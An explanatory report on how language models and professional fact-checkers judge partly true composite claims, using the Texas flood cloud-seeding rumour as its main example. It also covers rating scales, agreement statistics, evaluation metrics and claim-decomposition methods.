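# Evaluating language model fact verification on partly true composite claims

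## What partly true composite claims are and how machines check them

A composite claim is a statement that makes two or more assertions. It is partly true when at least one assertion is true and at least one is false. A common case joins a real event to an invented explanation, such as a flood that did happen but not for the stated reason. Such claims are hard to check because the event is easy to confirm, and a fact-checker can mistake evidence of the event for evidence of the explanation.

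Journalists and specialist organisations check claims by hand. Automated fact-checking gives some or all of that work to software, now mostly large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In *Integrating Causal Reasoning into Automated Fact-Checking*, Rebboud, Lisena and Troncy (2025) say that false cause-and-effect relations are a common reason to reject a claim, and that current automated methods lack dedicated causal reasoning.

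### A flood and a cloud-seeding flight

Early on 4 July 2025, the Guadalupe River rose 26 feet in 45 minutes at Hunt, a town in central Texas. The flash floods killed at least 134 people, according to a 15 July count in FactCheck.org's *Weather Modification Played No Role in Texas Floods*. Within days, social media users were blaming Rainmaker Technology Corporation, a California cloud-seeding company. Cloud seeding releases particles, typically silver iodide, into existing clouds to produce more rain. In short, the users claimed that the Guadalupe flooded on 4 July because Rainmaker seeded clouds on 2 July.

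The flight did take place, as Rainmaker confirmed. According to CBS News' *False claims link cloud seeding to deadly Texas floods, despite "zero evidence"*, the company seeded two small clouds at Runge, about 150 miles south of the county where the worst flooding later occurred. Czopek (2025) reported in *Naturally occurring rainfall caused deadly Texas flooding, not a corporation's cloud seeding*, a fact-check for the US organisation PolitiFact, that both clouds dissipated between 3 and 4 p.m. that day, more than 24 hours before the storm.

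Those times come from Rainmaker's chief executive, who had an obvious interest in the matter, but other evidence also contradicts the claim. An atmospheric scientist told FactCheck.org that seeding material usually stays in the air for two to four hours. Czopek quoted a meteorologist who said that seeding adds at most 20% more rain, and only from a cloud that already exists. AP's *No, weather modification did not cause the deadly flash floods in Texas* reports that the storms behind the flood did not exist two days earlier, and that forecasters had predicted rain for that weekend before the flight took off. The water came from the remnants of Tropical Storm Barry, which stalled over steep, flood-prone country. PolitiFact rated the claim False, although two of its three parts are true.

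A scientist quoted in Science Feedback's *Texas floods not caused by cloud seeding or dam release* dates the flight to 1 July, while every other account, including Rainmaker's, gives 2 July. The difference does not affect the conclusion, but a program that checks the date as a separate point would find conflicting evidence.

### Taking "because" apart

A claim of the form "E because C" has an event part (E happened), a cause part (C happened or existed) and a causal link (C produced E). Kroeger's *Because as a two-place operator*, on LibreTexts, treats "because" as an operator, CAUSE(p, q), which holds only when p and q are both true and the truth of p brings about the truth of q. For example, a speaker cannot sensibly say that George VI became king because Edward VIII abdicated and then add that Edward did not abdicate.

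It follows that the link cannot be true on its own. Something that never happened produced nothing, and an event that never happened had no cause. Three independent parts would allow eight combinations of true and false, but this dependence leaves five:

- event, cause and link all true;
- event and cause true, link false;
- only the event true;
- only the cause true;
- nothing true.

In *CLEAR-3K*, Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar (2025) apply the same logic to 3,008 school exam questions, each of which pairs an assertion with a reason. Their four answer categories match the list above, except that none covers two false statements. They asked 21 openly available models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, whether the reason explained the assertion. All but one were worse at rejecting a bad explanation when both statements were true than when one was false. Qwen3-32B, for instance, rejected 90%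 of pairs with a false statement but only 69% of pairs in which both statements were true but unconnected. The items were textbook sentences, not news claims, and the models tested have since been replaced by newer ones. The result still supports treating a false link between real things as a different error from a cause that never existed.

A true causal link requires more than two true parts. Kroeger leaves the definition of causality to philosophers but mentions one way to think of it, which is that q would not have happened if p had not. *Towards a logic for 'because'* (Raidl and Rott, 2023) builds a formal version, in which "C because A" holds when A and C are both true and A makes a difference to C. A makes a difference if C must hold when we suppose A and must fail to hold when we suppose that A is false. The Texas claim fails the second condition because, without the flight, Barry's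 remnants would still have dropped their rain and the river would still have flooded.

Their account also explains why small changes of wording matter. They write that it makes sense to say your letter will arrive by express because you paid an extra fee, but it is odd to say your letter will arrive because you paid the fee, since it would have arrived anyway. In the same way, "the rain was heavier because the climate has warmed" could be true while "the river flooded because the climate has warmed" is not. A checker who paraphrases the event part loosely may judge a different claim.

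Denying a "because" claim can also be ambiguous. "The river didn't flood because of cloud seeding" can mean that the river flooded for another reason, or that it didn't flood and seeding was why. Kroeger traces this ambiguity to the scope of the negation, which can cover the whole sentence or only one clause. A bare verdict of "false" on a "because" claim is similarly unclear, since a reader can't tell which part is wrong.

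### Neighbouring kinds of claim

The Texas flood supplies an example of most of the claims that people confuse with one another.

| Type | Event part | Cause part | Causal link | Texas version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented link | true | true | false | The river flooded because Rainmaker seeded clouds |
| Invented cause | true | false | false | The river flooded because of a dam release |
| Half-truth by omission | true | true | hinted at | Rainmaker seeded clouds in Texas two days before the flood |
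| List of unrelated facts | true | true | none | The river flooded in 2025, the year of a Florida law against weather modification |
| Exaggeration | true | true | real, but overstated | Climate change doubled the rainfall |
| Disputed cause | true | true | open | The river rose as high as it did because of climate change |

The dam release claim appeared in a TikTok video with more than 500,000 views. Science Feedback found no reports that any such release had triggered the flood, so a checker could reject the claim by searching for the alleged cause. For the seeding claim, the same search confirms that seeding took place. EBU Spotlight's *Questions raised over role of cloud seeding in deadly Texas floods* judged that the circulating map and activity report were genuine but, in all likelihood, falsely connected to the flood. The documents were good evidence of seeding but no evidence that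 it caused the flood.

Half-truths by omission are a different problem because every stated part is accurate. *Beware of deception* (2023) lists exaggeration and hidden facts as different forms of half-truth. It gives the example of a notice that electronic gadgets will be mandatory for a census, which omits that the government will supply them. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, attributes the problem to the gap between what a sentence strictly means and what a reader infers from it, so a logically sound claim can still mislead. One way to look for this gap is to compare what a short text suggests with what a fuller one supports. *RCMN* (2026) describes a dataset, MM-Misleading, that does this with news previews and their full articles.

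An invented link can be hard to tell from a half-truth by omission. An X post quoted by AP never used the word "because". Its author said that Rainmaker had flown a cloud-seeding mission, that the worst flood in the area's history came two days later, and that the company exists to increase rain, then asked why corporations are allowed to interfere with the weather. Most readers would take that as a causal claim. A checker who reads it literally would find only separate statements to confirm, plus one to correct, because the author wrongly placed the flights over the flooded area. Someone therefore has to decide what the post asserts before judging whether it is true.

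Disputed causes need separate treatment because the right answer may be that nobody yet knows. Scientists broadly agreed in July 2025 that warming had added to the Texas rain, but not on how much. One researcher told FactCheck.org that the increase was at least 7% and possibly 20%, and that the effect on the height of the river was harder to establish. Another estimated 10–15% for Science Feedback and said that formal attribution studies, which compare the event with a modelled world without warming, had not yet been done. A test set that labelled the climate claim "false" alongside the seeding claim would penalise a model for a correct answer. Labels for disputed causes also need a date, because later studies can settle the question.

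### From claim to verdict

Automated fact-checking commonly has four stages, which *ContextClaim* (2026) lists as detecting claims worth checking, matching them against earlier fact-checks, retrieving evidence, and verifying the claim. For a composite claim, designers may add a step that splits it. Applied to the flood, the process goes as follows:

1. The system receives the sentence "The Guadalupe flooded on 4 July because Rainmaker seeded clouds on 2 July". A match with an existing fact-check could end the work here.
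2. If the design includes decomposition, a model splits the sentence into sub-claims, smaller statements that the system can check one by one: the river flooded, Rainmaker seeded clouds, the seeding caused the flood.
3. A search component retrieves evidence for each sub-claim, such as weather service records, the flight report and meteorologists' statements.
4. A model compares each sub-claim with its evidence and assigns a label. Here the labels should be "supported", "supported" and "refuted".
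5. An aggregation rule turns those labels into one verdict. If every part must hold, the claim is refuted. If the majority wins, two true parts outvote the false link and the claim comes out as true.

Splitting can also remove the false part of a claim. If the model produces only the sub-claims about the river and the clouds, the link is lost and everything that remains is true. *SoK* calls the evidence on decomposition mixed and finds no criterion in the literature it surveyed that would guarantee splitting preserves a claim's truth.

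The link is also the hardest part to find evidence for. Si, Zhao and colleagues (2024) observe in *CHECKWHY* that older test sets mostly concern who, what, when and where, questions that a system can answer by matching a claim to separate pieces of text. A "why" claim needs intermediate steps. In their example, military crises led to a financial crisis, Rome issued more money in response, and the silver content of the Roman denarius fell. For the Texas claim, the chain would have to run from the flight, through particles still in the air two days later, to a large increase in rain. It fails because the particles would not have stayed in the air that long. A retrieval system that searches only for "Rainmaker" and "flood" may miss the document that says how long silver iodide lasts.

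Asking a chatbot directly combines all of these steps in one exchange, in which the user types the whole sentence and gets back a paragraph. Many chatbots now search the web first, so the two approaches differ in what the user can inspect rather than in retrieval. A pipeline has a fixed set of labels, a recorded verdict for each part and a known rule for combining them, while a chatbot's answer may not show which part failed. A chatbot's answers can also change from one exchange to the next. During the Texas floods, Grok, the chatbot on X, correctly rejected the seeding story, but it first attributed the deaths to cuts to the weather service and later answered that no evidence directly linked the cuts to the deaths.

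### Measuring how often the verdict is right

Researchers score these systems by comparing their labels with those of human annotators. Suppose a model judges 20 claims, of which 10 are refuted, 6 supported and 4 mixed. "Mixed" here means any label between true and false; fact-checkers use different scales for such claims.

| Correct label | Model answers "refuted" | Model answers "supported" | Model answers "mixed" |
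|---|---|---|---|
| Refuted (10) | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Supported (6) | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Mixed (4) | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Accuracy is the share of all claims that the model labeled correctly, here 15 of 20, or 75%. For a given label, precision is the share of the model's uses of it that were correct, and recall is the share of claims deserving the label that received it. The model answered "mixed" once and was right, so its precision on that label is 1. It missed three of the four mixed claims, so its recall is 0.25. Those three misses are cases of overcommitment, where the model answered "supported" or "refuted" but the evidence justified only a weaker label.

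F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is low if either is low. F1 is 0.8 for "refuted", 0.8 for "supported" and 0.4 for "mixed". Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the three, 0.67, so the four mixed claims count as much as the ten refuted ones. If the model had labelled its one correct mixed claim "refuted" instead, accuracy would fall only to 70%, but macro-F1 would fall to 0.52.

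The choice of measure matters because mixed labels are rare in real collections. AVeriTeC, a set of 4,568 real-world claims, uses four labels: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, and conflicting evidence or cherry-picking. Rebboud and colleagues filtered its training portion for claims with usable causal relations and dropped those labelled "not enough evidence". Of the 1,759 claims that remained, only 112 were labelled "conflicting". A model that never used that label could reach 94% accuracy on such a set, but its macro-F1 could not exceed two-thirds. The label is also narrower than "partly true", because it describes evidence that points both ways. The evidence on the Texas seeding claim confirms the flight and the flood but rules out the link between them, so the right label under AVeriTeC's definitions is "refuted".

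Rebboud and colleagues also used macro-F1 to compare two ways of judging causal claims. Their system extracts cause-and-effect relations from the claim and the evidence, then applies fixed rules to them. It scored 0.50 on 86 hand-picked claim–evidence pairs. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model that was given each claim and all its evidence, scored 0.67. The size of its lead is uncertain because the pairs came from only 60 claims and some of them may have been in the model's training data. Many of the rule-based system's failures began at the extraction step, where it cut event descriptions so short that later comparisons became unreliable.

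## How professional fact-checkers grade claims that are partly true

Test sets for language models often take their claims, and sometimes their correct labels, from professional fact-checkers. Many fact-checking organisations grade claims on a scale with steps between true and false, but they define the steps differently. Two organisations can therefore agree on every fact in a partly true composite claim and still give it different ratings.

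### PolitiFact's ratings and its rule for compound statements

PolitiFact, which began in 2007 as a project of a Florida newspaper, rates claims in American politics on its Truth-O-Meter scale. Its co-founder Bill Adair set out the definitions of the ratings in *Principles of PolitiFact* (2013).

| Rating | Definition |
|---|---|
| True | Accurate, with nothing significant missing |
| Mostly True | Accurate, but needs clarification or additional information |
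| Half True | Accurate in part, but omits something important or presents facts out of context |
| Mostly False | Has an element of truth, but ignores critical facts that would change the impression |
| False | Not accurate |
| Pants on Fire | Not accurate, and makes a ridiculous claim |

In practice, PolitiFact uses Half True both for claims that are partly wrong and for claims that leave out something important. The original definition, in Adair's *Behind the Meter* (2007), covered only the second kind. It described a Half True statement as accurate but incomplete or out of context. By the time of Adair's *Principles of PolitiFact Florida and the Truth-O-Meter* (2011), "accurate" had become "partially accurate", though Mostly False was still called Barely True. A Half True from 2007 may therefore not mean the same thing as one from 2013, which matters when using old PolitiFact verdicts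 as data.

The 2011 and 2013 documents both include a principle headed "Statements can be right and wrong", which covers compound statements, PolitiFact's term for composite claims. PolitiFact sometimes rates these as a whole, and when it does, Adair writes, "we rate the overall accuracy after looking at the individual pieces". The principle sets no weights for the pieces, so editors must decide whether a false causal link outweighs a true event, or how many parts have to fail before a claim drops from Half True to Mostly False.

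For example, an Obama campaign advertisement said that Mitt Romney and Paul Ryan had both backed proposals to outlaw abortion even after rape or incest. Adair explained that PolitiFact rated the claim Half True because it was accurate for Ryan but did not describe Romney's position. A "because" claim is harder to grade part by part, since its parts depend on one another.

The reporter suggests a rating and discusses it with three editors, who decide by majority vote, according to WRAL's *How we determine Truth-O-Meter ratings* (2019). They ask whether the statement is literally true, whether it can be read another way, whether the speaker proved it, and how PolitiFact handled similar statements before. PolitiFact added these questions before the 2012 election, according to the American Press Institute, partly because outsiders complained that it sometimes relied too heavily on context. The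 researcher Lucas Graves sat in on 25 of these meetings. According to Ballotpedia's *The methodologies of fact-checking*, he saw that they often took 10 to 15 minutes and usually ended in unanimity, but a few disagreements lasted hours, and PolitiFact once had to replace a panellist who could not decide. The scale still has six steps, according to Ballotpedia's profile of PolitiFact, and PolitiFact was still using it in 2026.

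None of PolitiFact's six ratings means "unproven". PolitiFact puts the burden of proof on the speaker. During the 2012 campaign, Senator Harry Reid said someone had told him that Romney paid no taxes for ten years. Nieman Lab pointed out that nobody could know whether Romney had really paid no taxes until someone produced evidence, but PolitiFact rated the claim Pants on Fire. A "False" rating can therefore mean either that the evidence contradicts an alleged cause or only that the speaker offered no evidence for it.

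### Other scales, and organisations without one

Snopes rates claims on a five-step scale from True to False and also uses special labels such as Miscaptioned. Propaganda Critic's *Debunking Rumors With Snopes* reproduces the rating definitions as they stood in 2018. These definitions depend on which elements of a claim are primary. A claim is Mostly False if its primary elements are demonstrably false, although some ancillary details may be accurate, and it is a Mixture if it has significant elements of both truth and falsity. Snopes also has an Unproven rating for claims that nobody can establish or definitively refute.

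Under these definitions, the rating of the Texas cloud-seeding claim would depend on what the editor took to be its main point. If the main point is the explanation for the flood, the flight and the flood are accurate details and the claim fits Mostly False. If all three parts count equally, it fits Mixture. Snopes rates the specific wording of the "Claim" statement on each page, according to its *Fact Check Ratings*, whereas PolitiFact's editors also consider what the speaker said before and after.

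The Washington Post Fact Checker awarded up to four Pinocchios, which its editor Glenn Kessler defined in a 2013 guide that Ballotpedia quotes. One Pinocchio means some omissions and exaggerations but no outright falsehoods. Two means significant omissions or exaggerations, possibly with a factual error. Three means a significant factual error or an obvious contradiction, and four is for "whoppers". The scale measures how badly a statement misleads, so a statement with no false part can still earn two Pinocchios. Kessler also reserved the right to give a politician more Pinocchios for repeating a statistic that fact-checkers had already debunked, so the same sentence could receive different ratings on different dates even if the facts had not changed.

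Meta enlisted outside fact-checkers to rate posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. It announced the end of the programme in the United States in January 2025, as Holan, PolitiFact's former editor-in-chief, records. The guidelines in Meta's *Content ratings fact-checkers use*, from May 2024, deal with false explanations more specifically than the others do, and they spread them over three ratings:

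- False includes conspiracy theories that explain events as the secret work of individuals or groups, even if they cite true information.
- Partly False includes a mix of true and false key claims in which the false ones do not predominate.
- Missing Context is for content that implies a false claim without stating it, for example by highlighting correlated data to suggest a causal effect that is verifiably false.

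A post saying that a company had secretly engineered the Texas flood would fall under False. A post that only mentioned the flight alongside the flood and let readers draw that conclusion would fit Missing Context better, although both posts could leave readers with the same belief.

FactCheck.org and Britain's Full Fact publish written conclusions without ratings. In an article quoted by Ballotpedia, former FactCheck.org director Brooks Jackson argued that there is no agreed method for measuring how false a statement is when it falls between clearly true and provably false. His example was a senator who said that a majority of Americans were conservative. In the poll at issue, 40% called themselves conservative, 35% moderate and 21% liberal. PolitiFact rated the statement Mostly True and later Half True. Jackson would have called it false and added that "conservative" was still the most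 common answer. Readers of a conclusion like his learn exactly what was wrong, but researchers have no label to count.

Some local US outlets publish "fact briefs" with yes-or-no answers instead of graded ratings, according to the Reporters' Lab, which tracks fact-checking projects. This format suits a question with a single assertion, such as "Did cloud seeding cause the Texas flood?", but a post with five claims may not have a clear yes-or-no answer.

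### Real events with false or doubtful causes

In its first years, PolitiFact took claims of credit and blame literally. If someone said that jobs had gone up since a governor took office, and they had, PolitiFact rated the claim True. In *Tuning the Truth-O-Meter* (2012), Adair wrote that about a year earlier the editors had realised they were avoiding the speaker's real point. They began to rate such claims as compound statements, checking the numbers first and then asking economists whether the politician's policies had much to do with the change. They rated many of these claims Half True, because the numbers were often right but a single executive's policies have a relatively small effect on a large economy. A dataset that includes ratings from before and after this shift in method will contain similar claims with different labels.

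Adair wrote the article to explain a correction. In his 2012 State of the Union address, Barack Obama said that businesses had created more than three million jobs in 22 months, and that the previous year had brought the most new jobs since 2005. The figures were right. PolitiFact's editors wavered between Half True and Mostly True and settled on Half True, because they thought Obama was implicitly crediting his own policies. He had just mentioned jobs lost "before our policies were in full effect". After hearing from readers, the editors decided they had given the implied link too much weight and changed the rating to Mostly True.

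Donald Trump said in July 2025 that he had "stopped six wars." This claim also combines an outcome with a cause, because it asserts that six wars stopped and that he caused them to stop. PolitiFact rated it Mostly False.

In April 2021 a rumour said that the rapper DMX had received a COVID-19 vaccine days before his heart attack. The heart attack was real, but the vaccination was in doubt. Snopes rated the claim Unproven on 9 April. Three days later PolitiFact rated it False and cited Snopes' article, noting that the claim had been unproven at that time. *"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) gives this as an example of how timing can produce different ratings. PolitiFact's rule on the burden of proof would also favour a False rating.

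The Texas cloud-seeding claim received a rating of False, even though two of its parts were true and the next rating up, Mostly False, is for claims with an element of truth.

In these few cases, PolitiFact rated a claim above False when the alleged cause was real and could have contributed to the event, as a president's policies or diplomacy might. It rated a claim False when the alleged cause could not have produced the event, or when it found that the cause had not happened at all. The pattern is only suggestive because the cases differ in other ways too, with two coming from presidents taking credit and two from social media rumours. But the cases do show that a dataset builder cannot assume that a claim giving a false cause for a true event will get a middle rating.

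Fact-checkers can still separate the parts of a claim in the article that accompanies the rating. In a December 2025 headline, PolitiFact accepted that US health care costs were rising but denied that Obamacare, the 2010 health insurance law, was the key culprit.

### The dispute over rating several facts at once

Uscinski and Butler (2013), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, objected to "treating a statement containing multiple facts as if it were a single fact" and to rating predictions. They argued that both practices assume that facts are unambiguous and leave no room for genuine political debate.

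Amazeen (2015), in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, replied that Uscinski and Butler's sample was flawed because it drew on outlets that did not check facts regularly or consistently, and so reproduced the selection effects they were criticising. She also treated agreement between fact-checkers as a sign of accuracy. Uscinski (2015), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)*, answered that shared political bias could explain the agreement just as well. He added that Amazeen had ignored the difference between verifiable facts and "contestable claims about the causes of political, social, and economic phenomena".

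Amazeen's point about sampling concerns how common the bad practices are. It does not answer the objection to rating several facts at once, which PolitiFact openly does. PolitiFact's better defence is that its reporters examine the parts separately and explain them in the article, so the rating serves as a summary and readers can find out which part failed. A dataset that stores only the claim and the rating loses that explanation, so Uscinski and Butler's objection applies more strongly to the dataset than to the original fact-check.

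The objection to rating causal claims is stronger for political, social and economic causes than for physical ones. A commentary from AEI, a conservative-leaning US think tank, applied it to the "six wars" verdict and argued that, without an "objective and definitive counterfactual", Mostly False was a difference of opinion on the evidence. The counterfactual is what would have happened without Trump, the same test that Raidl and Rott's account of "because" requires, and nobody can rerun the diplomacy of 2025 to find out. For the Texas flood, though, meteorologists could say with confidence that the storm would have dropped its rain without the seeding flight. Uscinski limits his criticism to political, social and economic causes, so it largely doesn't apply to a physical explanation like this one. For jobs, wars and prices, the right verdict will more often be that the cause is disputed.

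### How often fact-checkers agree

Researchers report agreement as a plain percentage or as Cohen's κ (kappa), which corrects for matches expected by chance. If *p* is the observed share of matching ratings and *c* is the share expected by chance, κ = (*p* − *c*) ÷ (1 − *c*). A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

*Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018) compared PolitiFact with the Washington Post Fact Checker. The sample consisted of 1,178 PolitiFact articles and 325 Post articles about statements by the 2016 presidential candidates (Lee et al., 2023, *Appendix C*). Only 77 claims appeared in both. The two organisations agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less often on claims in the range Lim described as "Half True" or "Mostly False".

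An earlier draft reported a κ of 0.52, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017). Lim called that much lower than social scientists accept when they code data. The Patriot Post (2024), a conservative opinion site, gives the published figures as 49 matches out of 77 and a κ of 0.47, which imply that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 31% of the claims.

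These figures depend partly on how Lim matched the Post's Pinocchios to PolitiFact's six ratings, because the two scales have no official conversion. The sample is also small, with 77 claims, only some of which fall in the middle of the scale. Poynter (2017), writing about the draft, called its conclusions imperfect but accepted the underlying concern, describing ratings as the result of an editorial method, not a scientific one.

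Lee and colleagues used a much larger collection: 11,639 Snopes articles and 10,710 from PolitiFact, published between January 2016 and August 2022. Software matched claims by the similarity of their wording. Of the 749 Snopes claims with a PolitiFact counterpart, 521, or 69.6%, had the same rating. The researchers then merged True with Mostly True, and False with Mostly False, which raised agreement only to 74.2%. They also read all 228 pairs with different ratings and sorted them by cause:

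| Reason for the different ratings | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Snopes has finer categories, such as Miscaptioned or Satire | 98 |
| The fact-checkers focused on different aspects | 59 |
| The claims were similar, but the key information differed | 57 |
| Snopes checked first and found the claim Unproven | 13 |
| The verdicts contradicted each other | 1 |

Lee and colleagues conclude from this that Snopes and PolitiFact agree closely, with one real contradiction in 749. That is fair as to the facts, but the 59 differences of focus matter a good deal for composite claims, because they include cases where the fact-checkers agreed on the facts and weighed them differently. One claim was that members of Congress had given themselves a 21% pay raise. Both organisations found that salaries had not changed since 2009. Snopes rated the claim False, while PolitiFact rated it Mostly False because lawmakers'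 office budgets had gone up.

The one contradiction arose because Snopes and PolitiFact interpreted a word differently. Ben Carson had written in 2014 that "anyone" involved in voter fraud should be deported and lose their citizenship. Both organisations checked a later claim that he had said this about illegal immigrants who vote. Snopes took "anyone" to refer to immigrants and rated the claim Mostly True, but PolitiFact thought it could mean any American and rated the claim Mostly False.

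Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, compared PolitiFact and the Post again, this time on statements Trump made as president. The Post had also checked 77.4% of the PolitiFact statements they looked for, far more than Lim's one in ten, because it had tried to catalogue every false or misleading thing Trump said. The two organisations agreed moderately on how deceptive a statement was and almost completely on its basic truth or falsity. The second result is less impressive because both lists contained only statements that someone had already judged at least partly deceptive. The Post's database held only statements with two or more Pinocchios, and the main PolitiFact sample left out everything rated True or Mostly True.

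Individual fact-checkers can differ as well. According to The Patriot Post, three fact-checkers in a 2021 study by Allen and colleagues rated the same 207 articles and agreed unanimously on 49.3% of them, with a κ of 0.38 (using the version for more than two raters).

These samples all mixed many kinds of claims, so they do not measure how often fact-checkers agree on claims that give a false cause for a true event. The closest evidence is a small comparison by Marietta and colleagues (2015), which Lee and colleagues summarise. It found that three fact-checking organisations agreed that climate change exists but disagreed about the consequences of the national debt, which is a question of cause and effect.

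### From ratings to dataset labels

Datasets that reuse fact-checkers' ratings usually pair each rating with a short version of the claim, but the rating may depend on something outside that text. Obama's sentence about jobs was identical under Half True and Mostly True, and a model that sees only the sentence cannot tell how strongly the rest of the speech implied credit. Fact-checkers also differ in which claims they choose to check. In the collection that Lee and colleagues assembled, 28.65% of Snopes' articles ended in True or Mostly True, compared with 10.95% of PolitiFact's. A model trained on both could improve its score by recognising Snopes' wording, without checking any claims.

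Researchers often merge ratings, either to compare organisations or to give a model fewer classes. The table applies two ways of merging to the PolitiFact cases above. The three-label version follows Lee and colleagues and keeps Half True as a separate mixed label. The two-label version counts Half True as false, much as Markowitz and colleagues grouped it with the deceptive ratings.

| Claim | PolitiFact's rating | Three labels | Two labels |
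|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud seeding caused the Texas flood | False | false | false |
| Trump stopped six wars | Mostly False | false | false |
| Romney and Ryan both backed the abortion proposals | Half True | mixed | false |
| Obama on jobs, first rating | Half True | mixed | false |
| Obama on jobs, revised rating | Mostly True | true | true |

With three labels, the claim about the wars gets the same label as the one about cloud seeding, although under PolitiFact's definitions only the first contains an element of truth. With two, the abortion advertisement gets that label too, despite being right about one of the two men, and the one-step correction to the Obama rating changes that claim's label from false to true. A researcher could avoid that change by counting Half True as true, but the advertisement would then also count as true, despite its false part. Even the full six-point scale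 does not record which part of a claim failed, so a model could choose the right label for the wrong reason.

AVeriTeC's four labels describe the evidence instead: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, and conflicting evidence or cherry-picking. PolitiFact's ratings can't be converted to these labels with a simple table. PolitiFact rated the abortion advertisement Half True, but the evidence contradicts the ad's statement about Romney, so "refuted" is the natural label. A claim rated Half True because it is accurate but leaves out important context belongs under cherry-picking. PolitiFact rated Reid's story about Romney's taxes Pants on Fire, but the AVeriTeC label would be "not enough evidence" because nothing confirms or contradicts the story. Snopes' Unproven rating corresponds more directly to that label.

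AVeriTeC reports a κ of 0.619 for agreement between annotators on the verdict. If the four labels were equally likely by chance, annotators would have agreed on about 71% of claims. This κ is higher than Lim's, but the two are only loosely comparable because AVeriTeC's annotators shared one set of labels, while PolitiFact and the Post each used their own.

Two annotators can also have a high overall κ without ever agreeing on a rare label. Suppose each labels the same 100 claims, using "refuted" 60 times, "supported" 34 times and "conflicting" 6 times. They never choose "conflicting" for the same claim, but they agree on all 88 claims that neither gave that label. Their κ is still 0.77. A researcher needs the agreement figure for a dataset's mixed labels alone to know whether those labels are reliable.

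## Splitting a claim into parts

Decomposition gives each sub-claim its own evidence and verdict, so unlike a single rating, it should show which part of a claim failed. For a claim that one thing happened because of another, this works only if the sub-claims include the causal link.

### From a sentence to a list of sub-claims

Most current splitters are language models that follow written instructions. Suppose one of them receives a post that names Rainmaker and the Guadalupe and ends: "The river flooded on 4 July because they seeded clouds two days earlier." Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, have the model work through four steps for each sentence:

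1. Find the checkable content. The model keeps anything that evidence could confirm or refute and discards opinions, instructions and speculation.
2. Rewrite the sentence so that it stands alone. The model replaces "the river", "they" and "two days earlier" with names and a date from the surrounding text, which gives "The Guadalupe River flooded on 4 July because Rainmaker seeded clouds on 2 July".
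3. List the relationships in the sentence, such as cause, time order, comparison and negation.
4. Split the sentence into the smallest factual statements that preserve those relationships.

Without the rewriting step, a search engine would have to look for evidence about "they" and "the river". If the surrounding text doesn't make clear what a word refers to, the instructions require the model to stop instead of guessing.

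Splitters also add information that is not in the original sentence. In one of Magomere and colleagues' examples, a sentence describes the actor Harrison Ford as the son of a former radio actress named Dorothy and an advertising executive. The splitting method VeriScore produced the sub-claim that Ford's father was a former radio actress named Dorothy, and the pipeline then rejected the true sentence. To catch such errors, *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) recommends a filter that deletes any sub-claim the original sentence does not support. The filter removed an average of 1.2 out of 43.5 sub-claims per biography from the output of the paper's own splitter.

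A filter of this kind can only delete, so it does nothing when a splitter leaves out the causal link.

The link can also drop out before the claim is split. Magomere and colleagues instruct the model to exclude pure conclusions and unattributed speculation, which might cover a sentence such as "So the seeding must have caused the flood". Their instructions also treat a reported opinion as a fact about who said what. A verifier could therefore correctly label "Many Texans say the seeding caused the flood" as "supported" without looking into the flood.

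Working sentence by sentence can also miss relationships that span several sentences, as Magomere and colleagues acknowledge. In the X post about Rainmaker, for example, no single sentence contained the link.

### From atomic facts to learned splitting

*Generating Literal and Implied Subquestions to Fact-check Complex Claims* (Chen, Sriram and colleagues, 2022) addresses unstated links. Its dataset, ClaimDecomp, contains 1,200 PolitiFact claims. Annotators read each claim with the fact-checkers' explanation and wrote yes-or-no questions that the explanation answered. Literal questions follow from the claim's wording, while implied questions require outside knowledge. For example, one claim compared how the stock market moved when different presidents were elected and said that it crashed for Obama. An implied question was whether Obama caused the crash.

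Chen and colleagues then trained a model, T5-3B, to write the questions from the claim alone. On 50 test claims, it recovered 74% of the literal questions but only 18% of the implied ones. When it also had the fact-checkers' explanation as input, it recovered 95% and 50%. T5-3B is tiny by current standards, and a newer model would probably recover more. Still, the improvement suggests that some of the right questions become apparent only after seeing the evidence, which is a problem for pipelines because they usually split the claim before searching for evidence.

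FActScore, which Min and colleagues published in 2023, measures how much of a chatbot's long answer is true. As Wanner and colleagues describe it, a language model breaks each sentence into "independent facts", checks each one against a source such as Wikipedia, and reports the percentage that the source supports. Min and colleagues tested it on biographies, where a person's birthplace and profession are independent of each other, unlike the parts of a "because" claim.

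Wanner and colleagues found that the same biographies received different FActScores depending on which splitter they used, so the score partly measures the splitter. Their own splitter follows the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who held that the most basic facts are either properties of individuals or relations between them. Wanner and colleagues treat events as individuals, so "the seeding caused the flood" states a relation between two events and is its own sub-claim.

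To put the idea into practice, they rewrote the 21 worked examples that FActScore's prompt draws on. For each biography, the new splitter produced an average of 42.3 sub-claims supported by the original text, compared with about 32 for FActScore's. They use this count to measure quality, which is a problem for causal claims because a list of 42 correct sub-claims scores well even if it omits the one that matters.

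Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification*, also started from Russell and defined an atomic claim as one that cannot be split further without losing meaning. By that standard, a splitter may extract the event and the cause from a "because" sentence as additional sub-claims, but it must also keep a sub-claim stating that one caused the other. Their dataset has 4,956 sub-claims that people wrote for 500 Chinese question-and-answer pairs. GPT-3.5 and several small open models matched few of them word for word, even after seeing three examples.

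More recent methods learn how finely to split a claim. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (Lu, Ziems and colleagues, 2025) defines the atomicity of a statement as the base-2 logarithm of its number of facts, so one fact gives 0, two give 1 and four give 2. In its experiments, each verifier, the model that judges the sub-claims, was most confident at a particular atomicity. A Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters did best with one fact at a time, while a smaller T5 model trained for fact-checking did best with four.

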